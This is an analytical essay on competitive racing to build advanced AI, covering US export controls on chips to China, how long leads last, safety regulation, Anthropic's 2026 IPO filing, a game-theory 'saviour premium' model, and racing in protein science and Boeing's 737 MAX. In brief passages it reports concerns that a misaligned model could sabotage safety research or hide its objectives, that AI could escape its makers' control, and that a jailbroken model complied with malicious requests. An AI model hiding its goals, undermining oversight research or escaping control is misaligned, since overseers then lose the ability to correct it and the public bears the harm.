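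In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would license exports of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, called the decision "nuts". A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, defended it, arguing that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near. Otherwise, it argued, they might fail to hold China back while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The commentary also said that AI progress had reached a plateau, which is now outdated given the advances of 2026. Its main point still holds, because the value of a temporary lead depends on what a country can do before the lead disappears.

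Chinese developers have found ways around the controls. Alexander reports that they trained well-known models such as DeepSeek and Kimi mainly on American chips, which they had stockpiled before the controls began or smuggled in, especially through Singapore and Malaysia. The American agency responsible for stopping the smuggling has about $50 million a year to spend on enforcing the chip controls, which experts consider too little.

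It is unclear how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls hindered their innovation, but this provides little evidence about the developers that need the chips. Abiri also thinks the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. Alexander disputes this because he finds no good evidence that Chinese models use computing power more efficiently than American ones.

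Controls that work could make the race either safer or more dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile laggard takes the greatest risks when it is behind but still close enough to win. Controls would make it more careful if they put victory out of its reach, but could make it less careful if they turned a level race into a narrow American lead. The controls might also convince Chinese leaders that an American victory would be worse than they had thought.

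### Whether China wants the same prize

A country has much less reason to race to AGI if no other country is racing. Chinese leaders regard AI as a matter of national power. Abiri quotes speeches in which President Xi Jinping urged China to occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies (2018) and called AI a strategic technology (2025). Alibaba's chief executive has also announced a roadmap towards superintelligence. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders do not believe in superintelligence, but he considers Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, an exception.

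Alexander thinks China is following a different plan, which some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production and accept models one or two years behind in the meantime. It would try to win by using AI more widely, in factories, robots, drones and missile targeting. If superintelligence never arrived, a slightly worse model in thousands of factories could be worth more than a better one that mostly answered questions. If it did arrive, being one or two years behind could be disastrous, so a government that expected it soon would be unlikely to choose this plan.

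The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". He finds no support for it in China's public statements or in what is known of its investments. Rendall and colleagues quote him and agree that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence. They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which benefits from competitive policies and often has better information than the public.

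Abiri warns that the Chinese government's internal discussions are hard to observe, so researchers have to infer its aims from speeches and published rules. A secret programme would produce few public statements, although its data centres would be hard to hide. Much of the evidence on China's aims also dates from 2025, before the large advances of 2026, and the government could change its aims before researchers publish new findings.

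Available evidence suggests that several Chinese companies want to build AGI or superintelligence, while the state is more interested in industrial and military uses. China would still be an American rival with these priorities, but a state that expects to do well from second place has less reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could convince Chinese leaders that they have to race too.

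### How long a lead would last

A government may need a large lead in AI to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Supporters of racing tend to assume that, at some level, AI would let its owner dominate everyone one level below. But dominance might require a gap of 15 levels, and a rival would have many chances to catch up before the gap became that wide. Military power also depends on having many weapons, which take time to build.

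A rival could catch up by stealing a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop the best-funded state attackers. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. A rival could also catch up by training its own model on a public model's answers, a method called distillation.

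Theft would undermine Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on safety. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and pauses for six months to test a dangerous model. If China steals the model on the first day of the pause, it can spend those six months improving it. The pause would then help the less careful country, so Aschenbrenner wants much stronger security first.

Abiri has evidence that American leads have shrunk quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. But scores on an old test converge once every good model can answer nearly all the questions. The gap has narrowed less when measured in time, and was still about eight months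 in CAISI's April 2026 evaluation.

A rival that could not catch up might resort to sabotage. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation from China, perhaps a cyberattack.

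### Why a short lead might still matter

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that if AI systems began to improve their successors very quickly, a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. If research ran at ten times its present speed, a country seven months behind would trail by nearly six years of progress at today's rate. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might be able to disable a rival's armed forces by hacking alone, before anyone had time to build new weapons.

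This reply weakens the argument from fast followers, because a rival that used to catch up in seven months might no longer have that long. But it depends on two uncertain conditions. Progress would have to keep accelerating instead of running into diminishing returns, and the leader would have to prevent theft throughout. AI could help attackers as well as defenders.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, argue that a state gains a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is now, AI would advance as much during a three-month test as it now does in 30 months. The case that a short lead would be decisive is therefore strongest when progress is fast, which is also when the winner is most likely to lose control.

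Rapid progress makes a loss of control more likely but not certain. A government might judge that it had a 70% chance of keeping control and prefer that to certain defeat. That choice would be reasonable only if defeat were both likely and nearly as bad as losing control. China appears to be pursuing a different goal, which is a reason to doubt that defeat is likely.

### The rival as an argument against safety rules

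Foreign competition can also affect policy at home. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race and restore them afterwards. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law.

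China has made similar concessions. Its 2023 rules for generative AI kept security assessments and strict controls on content, but officials dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft. Abiri sees this as a narrower version of the American pattern, since the Communist Party still puts ideological control first. If each government uses the other's lighter rules to justify its own, both may end up with less protection than either wanted, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

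According to Abiri, giving up safety rules makes sense only if the resulting lead would last, the rules would slow developers noticeably, and the security gained would outweigh the new dangers. Alexander tested the claim about delay by looking at bills in California and New York that would mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He estimates that the tests would cost perhaps $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a future model. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. Stricter rules might add another 1%.

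If training costs rose by 2%, a tenfold American advantage in computing power would fall to about 9.8-fold. Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, so the United States would lose between three and six days of that lead. Exporting enough chips to cut the advantage to twofold would shorten the lead by between eight and 17 months. Alexander finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, such as the White House adviser David Sacks, also supported selling more chips abroad.

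These figures apply to modest rules. A law that held back every new model for three months would use up almost half of a seven-month lead, a far greater loss than its budget suggested. The loss would be smaller if the developer could keep using the model for its own research during the wait, but the law would also provide less protection, since a dangerous system might do harm inside the company. People who fear that regulation could make their country lose the race therefore have a stronger case against a long unilateral pause than against required testing.

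Abiri also argues that good rules can speed up innovation by making companies surer of what the law requires. Much of the research behind this idea concerns environmental regulation, so it may not apply to AI. Security rules have a more direct benefit, since a stolen model could eliminate the United States' entire lead. California's law, for example, requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft.

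Abiri concedes that giving up safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His case for keeping them depends on rivals catching up before the leader can do much with its advantage. Alexander accepts that the race matters but still supports the rules because they impose so little burden. He adds that China is having its own debate about whether it can be careful and still compete, and that American safety rules might strengthen the people there who want more caution.

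## What companies expect to gain by being first

A company with the best AI model can gain customers within weeks, while a country may wait years for a lead in AI to change the balance of power. In late 2026, Anthropic published unusually detailed financial figures as it prepared for its first public sale of shares. Its revenue from July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

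### Customers who can leave

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and a smaller share comes from subscriptions (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Customers who pay by usage can move some of their work to a rival without cancelling anything. The largest customers have the most to gain from comparing models. About 250 of them each brought in more than $10 million over the year to September (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

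Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase in Anthropic's revenue between the two quarters by about $600 million, or a tenth.

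Google released four models in seven weeks. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that the fourth was about as good a coding agent as Anthropic's best models, at about half the cost per task. At this pace, a company might expect a rival to overtake its new model in eight weeks. A four-week delay in releasing the model would then halve its time in the lead.

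Customers may be loyal to the AI company they already use. Those who were paying Anthropic in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's strong position largely to its early focus on business customers, who have good reason to pay for reliability if they trust a model with their code.

### Investors who pay for growth

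Anthropic's first public sale of shares, on 19 November, raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it the largest initial public offering ever in *AISN #86*. The valuation was about 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, so investors were paying mainly for expected growth. Mowshowitz reports that prediction-market estimates of the company's value fell by about 4% after news of the weak quarter. A 4% fall from $1.5 trillion would be $60 billion, more than three times the quarter's revenue.

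Companies also compete to reach investors first. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that some analysts thought investors might not be willing to fund two large AI offerings at once, so listing before OpenAI could be decisive. Axios warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be short-lived, partly because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. A company about to raise money has a strong reason to release its best model beforehand.

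Anthropic's shareholders cannot simply order it to hurry. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. This structure protects managers if they want to slow down, but it also leaves them free to hurry, and they still need money for chips and staff.

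### Staff, chips and automated research

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a researcher can gain a great deal by joining the company whose value will rise most. A leading company can also offer better models to work with and more computing power for experiments. The good researchers it attracts help it stay ahead, which attracts more. Some researchers also care how safely their employer works, so a company that became openly reckless might lose them.

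Chips are scarce, so companies pay heavily to get them at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, and said this cost significantly more than capacity it had booked for several years. It gave this spending and a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations as the main reasons why an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. A company that expects to lead can book chips years ahead at a lower price, but it needs enough customers to pay for them.

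Companies could gain the most from speed by using AI to do AI research. In *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, Anthropic argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow into a lasting lead as models take over more of the research. In the November filing, the company said it might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatically faster progress due to AI. Mowshowitz regards this self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

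Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and its AI makes its research 50% faster while a rival's weaker AI makes the rival's 20% faster. In a year, the leader does 18 months' worth of research at the old speed and the rival does 14.4. The lead grows from six months' worth of research to 9.6. It would grow more slowly if the rival copied the leader's methods, hired its staff or trained on its models' answers. It might not grow at all if the leader's AI researchers had more ideas than its chips could test.

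Skipping precautions is also dangerous when AI systems automate research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into later models. The company also told investors that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their objectives.

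### Harm that the company does not pay for

A company that releases a model early keeps the extra revenue, but other people bear much of the harm if the model causes an accident. Economists call this harm to outsiders an externality. Because of it, a company can profit from rushing even when the total harm is much larger than the gain.

A hypothetical company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model three months early. Doing so raises the chance of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point, which adds $10 billion in expected harm. But the company cannot pay more than it is worth, and limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. It can expect to gain at least $2 billion by hurrying, while society as a whole can expect to lose $7 billion.

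If G is the gain from haste, q the added chance of an accident, H the harm and W what the company is worth, haste pays when

G > q × min(H, W).

Once the harm exceeds W, any further harm has no effect on the company's decision. An accident costing $10 trillion would raise the expected harm in the example to $100 billion, but the company would still expect to lose only $1 billion. Tan found that a shared danger could have no effect on the decisions of two players in a race, and in this example harm beyond W has no effect even though the company has no rival.

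Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, has far more to lose than the company in the example, and a serious accident could ruin its share price even without a lawsuit. This gives it a real incentive to prevent accidents it would survive, but a much weaker one to prevent a catastrophe. Victims would have to prove who was responsible, and if everyone died there would be nobody to compensate.

Insurance could discourage carelessness, because insurers can charge careless companies more. But Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, premiums would not account for the largest harms.

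A company doesn't keep all the benefits of speed. If a new model helps to find a medicine three months sooner, patients may gain far more than the company earns. A company with no close rival could therefore release its models too slowly. In a close race, however, customers would soon get a similar model from someone else. Much of the winner's extra revenue comes from sales its rival would otherwise have made, and the public gains only a few weeks' earlier access in return for the added risk of rushing.

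Fixed spending commitments make delay more expensive. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Rijo says the main commitments run over the next two decades. Spread evenly, they would be about $11 billion a quarter, or two thirds of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company would owe this money even if it held back a model for more testing.

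Such bills could make a struggling company reckless. If caution meant certain bankruptcy and a hurried release offered a 30% chance of survival, shareholders would prefer the release, because they would lose no more if it failed. Anthropic is not close to that position, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. During a pause, its researchers could also use its computing power to study safety. The commitments would become a stronger reason to hurry if revenue stopped growing before the largest bills arrived.

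### The belief that one's own project is safer

Some people hurry because they think a disaster would be more likely if a rival won. In Tan's original model, the chance of catastrophe is the same whether the leader or the follower deploys. Tan then lets a player believe that its own AGI is safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. For simplicity, the follower receives none of the prize V. Deploying still lowers a player's payoff by I, and a catastrophe still lowers each player's payoff by D.

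If the player deploys first, it expects

π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I.

If the rival deploys first, the player expects

−(1 − π_rival)D.

To find the advantage of going first, subtract the second payoff from the first. The two terms with D no longer cancel, because −(1 − π_self)D + (1 − π_rival)D = D(π_self − π_rival). The advantage is therefore

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the harm the player expects to prevent by stopping a less careful rival from deploying. The player prefers to deploy first when V is above

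(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

Suppose that I is 1, π_self is 0.8 and D is 10. If the player thinks its rival is equally safe, it deploys once the prize is above 1.25. If it thinks its rival's chance of safety is 0.7, the premium is 10 × 0.1, or 1, which equals the cost of deploying, so the threshold falls to zero. Without a prize, the player would then expect to lose 3 whether it leads or follows, so any positive prize is enough to make it go first.

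The table shows how the threshold changes with the size of the catastrophe. The last column gives the prize that the same player would require if it had no rival.

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Rival equally safe | Rival less safe (0.7) | No rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 6.25 |

Greater danger makes a developer more cautious if it has no rival, but makes it hurry more if it distrusts a rival. With a loss of 20, a developer that distrusts its rival would deploy even an AGI that had negative value to it. The people who most fear a disaster may therefore hurry the most. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, who leads one of the three companies at the frontier, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

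Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, although at least one must be wrong. If each thinks its own chance of deploying safely is 0.8 and the other's is 0.7, both have a threshold of zero and would rush to deploy for even a tiny prize. But if the true chance is 0.7 for both, safety does not depend on which of them wins, and neither has a reason to go first for a prize below 1.43.

Such mistakes also affect who deploys first. Suppose five developers each have a 70% chance of building a safe system, and each misjudges its own chance by up to ten points in either direction. On average, the most confident of the five will believe its chance is about 77%, and it will deploy first. Tan connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", Bostrom and colleagues' term for the danger that arises when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone.

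### How companies make the case

Tan gives three examples of this reasoning. Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk founded xAI to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" because he thought OpenAI's and Google's systems were misaligned. Sam Altman has defended OpenAI's gradual releases as a way for society to get used to AI, and has presented a US-led democratic AGI as the only protection against authoritarian AGI.

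Tan interprets the arguments of Musk, Altman and Amodei as claims to be better at safety. That fits Musk's argument best. Altman's is partly about who should control AGI, and Amodei's is partly about influence, which a company might have without building the safest model. All three men give public reasons for doing what would also make their companies money, so it is hard to tell how much each motive matters.

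Anthropic's May 2026 paper on China, *2028*, argues that democracies should lead in AI because authoritarian governments could use it to automate repression, which has until now needed many people to carry out. It also warns about military uses, arguing that if a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure.

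Anthropic describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line, and says a close contest would be dangerous. If Chinese models were level with American ones or just behind them, companies in both countries would be under more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would be more reluctant to regulate. Anthropic therefore wants the United States to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, which it expects to go better if the United States is well ahead.

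Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a CAISI test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often let anyone download their models, and users can then remove the safeguards.

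These results mostly concern misuse by people. They are much weaker evidence of whether a system would escape its makers' control, which is the larger danger in Tan's model. Anthropic's models are not obviously safer than those of other American companies in that respect. Claude Mythos 5 did worst of all the models in AISI's simulated scenarios, but Anthropic's next models did far better, so which company is safer may change from one release to the next.

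The argument about China also does not show that Anthropic itself has to be at the frontier. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still keep the United States ahead. To justify its own haste, Anthropic must also argue that it is safer than those two companies or makes them more careful.

### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are also racing towards superintelligence, but object that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. They accuse it of using that reputation to attract investors, employees and the public while it races to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

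The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS also criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally and for lobbying to weaken safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, described something close to Tan's saviour premium when he warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

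The number of signatures is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it does not settle whether Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. People who want faster AI and people who want to stop it can sign the same statement for different reasons. Some signatories also have interests in the industry, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. A person could accept every charge in the statement and still think OpenAI or Google would be worse in Anthropic's place.

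Anthropic had responded to some of these criticisms before November. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for outside experts to test every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. He adds that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require companies to be open about safety. Rules like these would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, which is some evidence against the charge that it wants only self-serving regulation.

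The company's lobbying is harder to judge. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices became public. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some of what it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a first draft usually sets out what a company is asking for, so one this weak suggested that Anthropic would accept too little.

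Anthropic also has an answer to the complaint that it is racing towards something it fears. Mowshowitz takes its filing to mean that it would limit the pace of development only together with the rest of the industry, as Amodei had proposed in September. This position is consistent, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still hurry until there is one. But a company that merely wanted to look responsible could take the same position, because it requires nothing of the company until the others agree.

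### When the belief would be a good reason to race

The saviour premium depends on the rival deploying if the player does not. Suppose that the rival would go ahead only with probability r, and that otherwise nobody deploys and nothing changes. By waiting, the player then expects −r(1 − π_rival)D, and it should deploy only if V is above

(I + D[(1 − π_self) − r(1 − π_rival)])/π_self.

With the same numbers as before and a D of 10, the threshold is zero if the rival is certain to deploy, about 1.9 if it is equally likely to deploy or wait, and 3.75 if it is certain to wait. A greater danger is a reason to hurry only if r is above (1 − π_self)/(1 − π_rival), which is two-thirds here. Below that, someone who fears a disaster more should be more willing to wait, even if they are right that their rival is less safe.

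Each company has some reason to believe that a rival would go ahead if it held back, because it has several rivals. If three rivals each had an even chance of going ahead and decided independently, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one would. An effective agreement or law would lower every rival's chance of going ahead at once. The belief is therefore a better reason to race when nobody can enforce restraint than when a company could help bring it about.

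A safer company can also make its rivals more dangerous by entering the race. Suppose a developer without close competition would take enough time to have a 78% chance of building a safe AGI. A more careful company joins, and both hurry. The newcomer has an 80% chance of building a safe AGI, but the first developer's chance falls to 70%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance of safety is 75%. The newcomer would need a four-in-five chance of winning to bring the overall chance back to 78%.

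The newcomer could do better if it shared its safety research or persuaded governments to regulate, since that would make its rival safer too. Amodei calls this leverage, and the state laws Anthropic supported are some evidence for his argument. It is hard to know whether those laws would have passed without a frontier company's support, or whether they have made rivals careful enough to make up for the extra competition.

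Someone who races only for safety should be willing to let a safer rival win. If outside testers found that Google's next system was less likely to cause a disaster than Anthropic's, Anthropic's saviour premium would become negative and it would have a reason to wait, whereas a company racing for revenue would carry on. The tests that Amodei wants the government to require would give outsiders better evidence of which system is safer than a company's own assessment.

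## Speed and quality in other competitions

Nobody has built an AGI, so nobody can measure how much a race would lower its quality. Older competitions offer some evidence, but most are hard to learn from. The wartime atomic bomb project was rushed, for example, but there was no slower version to compare it with. A good test needs many similar projects that face different amounts of competition, and a measure of quality that the competitors cannot manipulate. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, comes unusually close to meeting these conditions.

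### The race to publish protein structures

Scientists who publish a discovery first get most of the credit for it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this affects the quality of scientists' research. They begin with a model of two scientists who work on the same project and cannot see each other's progress. Each decides how much to invest in getting started and then how long to work on it. Extra time improves the result, but it also gives the rival a better chance of publishing first.

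A scientist who spends time m on a project can expect credit of

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b].

P is the project's promise, the credit a perfect result would earn, and Q(m) is the share of that promise the scientist achieves. π is the chance of finishing first, and a and b are the shares of credit for first and second place. The term e^(−rm) makes credit worth less the later it comes. As m rises, Q(m) rises but π falls.

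A hypothetical biologist could publish a result today that achieves 80% of a project's promise, and be certain of being first. Three more months of work would raise this to 90%. If second place earns half the credit and the delay itself does no harm, waiting is better only if the chance that a rival publishes in those months is below 22%. If second place earns 80% of the credit, waiting is better as long as that chance is below 56%.

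Doubling a project's promise, P, doubles the value of both options, so promise affects this choice only by attracting more rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most promising projects and do them worst. It also predicts more rushing when rivals tend to start at about the same time.

Hill and Stein tested these predictions with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by 2018. To find a protein's structure, biologists usually grow a crystal of it, fire X-rays at the crystal and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. The archive records how finely the X-ray data resolve the crystal, how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles. Hill and Stein combined these measures into one index of quality. The archive calculates or checks the scores itself,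 so scientists cannot inflate them.

To estimate each project's promise, Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite the result within three years. They used only facts that a scientist would have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the number of earlier papers about it and the organism it came from. The prediction explained only about 18% of the variation in citations, so it is a rough guide to promise.

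Among about 16,000 structures from university and industry scientists, projects at the 90th percentile of promise were 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race than projects at the 10th, an increase of 60% on a base of about 6%. Scientists finished the more promising projects about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 25th percentile.

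### Whether rivalry was the cause

Larger structures tend to have lower scores, but the difference in quality shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein took size into account, so the difficulty of solving promising proteins cannot be the whole explanation. The same laboratory heads also did worse work on their promising projects than on their others, so the difference cannot arise only because careless scientists prefer promising projects.

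The best evidence comes from publicly funded groups that set out to map a wide range of proteins. These groups published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to worry about being first. SIEPR's *Race to the bottom*, a Stanford summary of an earlier version of the research, adds that the groups shared credit more equally. If promising proteins were merely harder to map, quality should have fallen just as much in these groups, but it did not.

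Quality also fell in the publicly funded groups, but by much less. After subtracting that fall, Hill and Stein attribute a 0.4 standard deviation difference in quality to competition, and a reduction of more than four months in the time taken. They consider 0.4 a cautious estimate because the publicly funded scientists may also have cared about being first.

The publicly funded groups were also faster overall, taking about seven months on average to go from X-ray data to a finished structure, while other scientists took about 20. Much of the gap probably arose because the funded groups seldom wrote papers, but their structures were at least as good, so working quickly does not have to mean cutting corners. These groups also spent longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, whereas scientists competing for credit spent less time on the promising ones.

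Structures that were actually part of a race had almost the same quality as those that were not, which fits the theory less well. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and many feared rivals never appear in the data. They therefore compared human proteins with others, since human proteins attract more competition, partly because of their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to involve a race, and this extra competition corresponded to about two months less work and a fall in quality of 0.2 standard deviations. The estimate is reliable only if human proteins are not harder to solve for some other reason. Human proteins were slightly simpler by the available measures, but those measures mostly reflect size.

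Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project suited to a top journal put the chance of a competitor at 72%, compared with 57% for a project suited to a middling journal. In a second question, biologists who read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that there was probably no rival.

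Their planned quality checks fell by only 3.4% overall, although plans to repeat the main experiment and run extra ones fell by 5% to 10%. They may therefore have saved some of the six months by working harder, or by dropping steps the survey did not cover. A wider survey with 8,237 responses, covering fields from ecology to social psychology, found that competition shortened planned work in every field and reduced planned checks in most.

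Fewer than one in ten scientists responded to the wider survey, and those who did were describing hypothetical projects. The archive records real work, but competition was not randomly assigned. Competition probably lowered quality, since both kinds of evidence suggest that it did.

### What the repairs cost

A lower-quality structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug generally requires a more precise one. About 35% of the structures from competing scientists missed a common threshold for drug design. But the quick publication of the coronavirus spike protein's structure in 2020 helped vaccine developers, who could not have waited years for a perfect version.

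Scientists later recovered about 75% of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. On average, the best version of a structure appeared 4.1 years after the first. Improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and repeating most of the work. In Hill and Stein's example, a team can spend a year on a good structure or six months on a poor one. If it rushes and another team then spends a year on a good structure, the two teams have spent 18 months on what one could have produced in 12.

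Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. Other assumptions about the cost of a structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The higher totals count every repeat, including many that brought no improvement, so the lower totals are a better guide to the cost of racing. None of the totals includes the harm from waiting years for a usable structure.

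Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced the pressure to rush. When a scientist announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left them to work out its structure. Several teams trying to grow crystals at once could be useful because success depends heavily on luck, whereas the later work depends more on patience. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

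### Boeing's answer to Airbus

A poor aircraft can harm people directly, which a poor protein structure rarely does. In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Its American rival Boeing was considering a completely new aircraft for later in the decade. But in spring 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By the end of August, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, which put new engines on a design from the 1960s. An industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

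According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing mounted the plane's new engines higher and further forward because they were larger, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although a Boeing employee had asked in 2015 whether this made it vulnerable.

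In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that the Boeing employees who checked the aircraft on the regulator's behalf had told the regulator about this. Boeing also got permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

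Boeing's managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down the schedule. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing to save money. The next year it rejected an engineer's request for an extra airspeed system, partly because of the cost and partly because pilots might then have needed simulator training, which Boeing wanted to spare its customers.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two new aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, more than twice the estimated saving from not designing a new aircraft. Haste therefore cost more than it saved, even for Boeing, but its managers did not know that when they made their choices.

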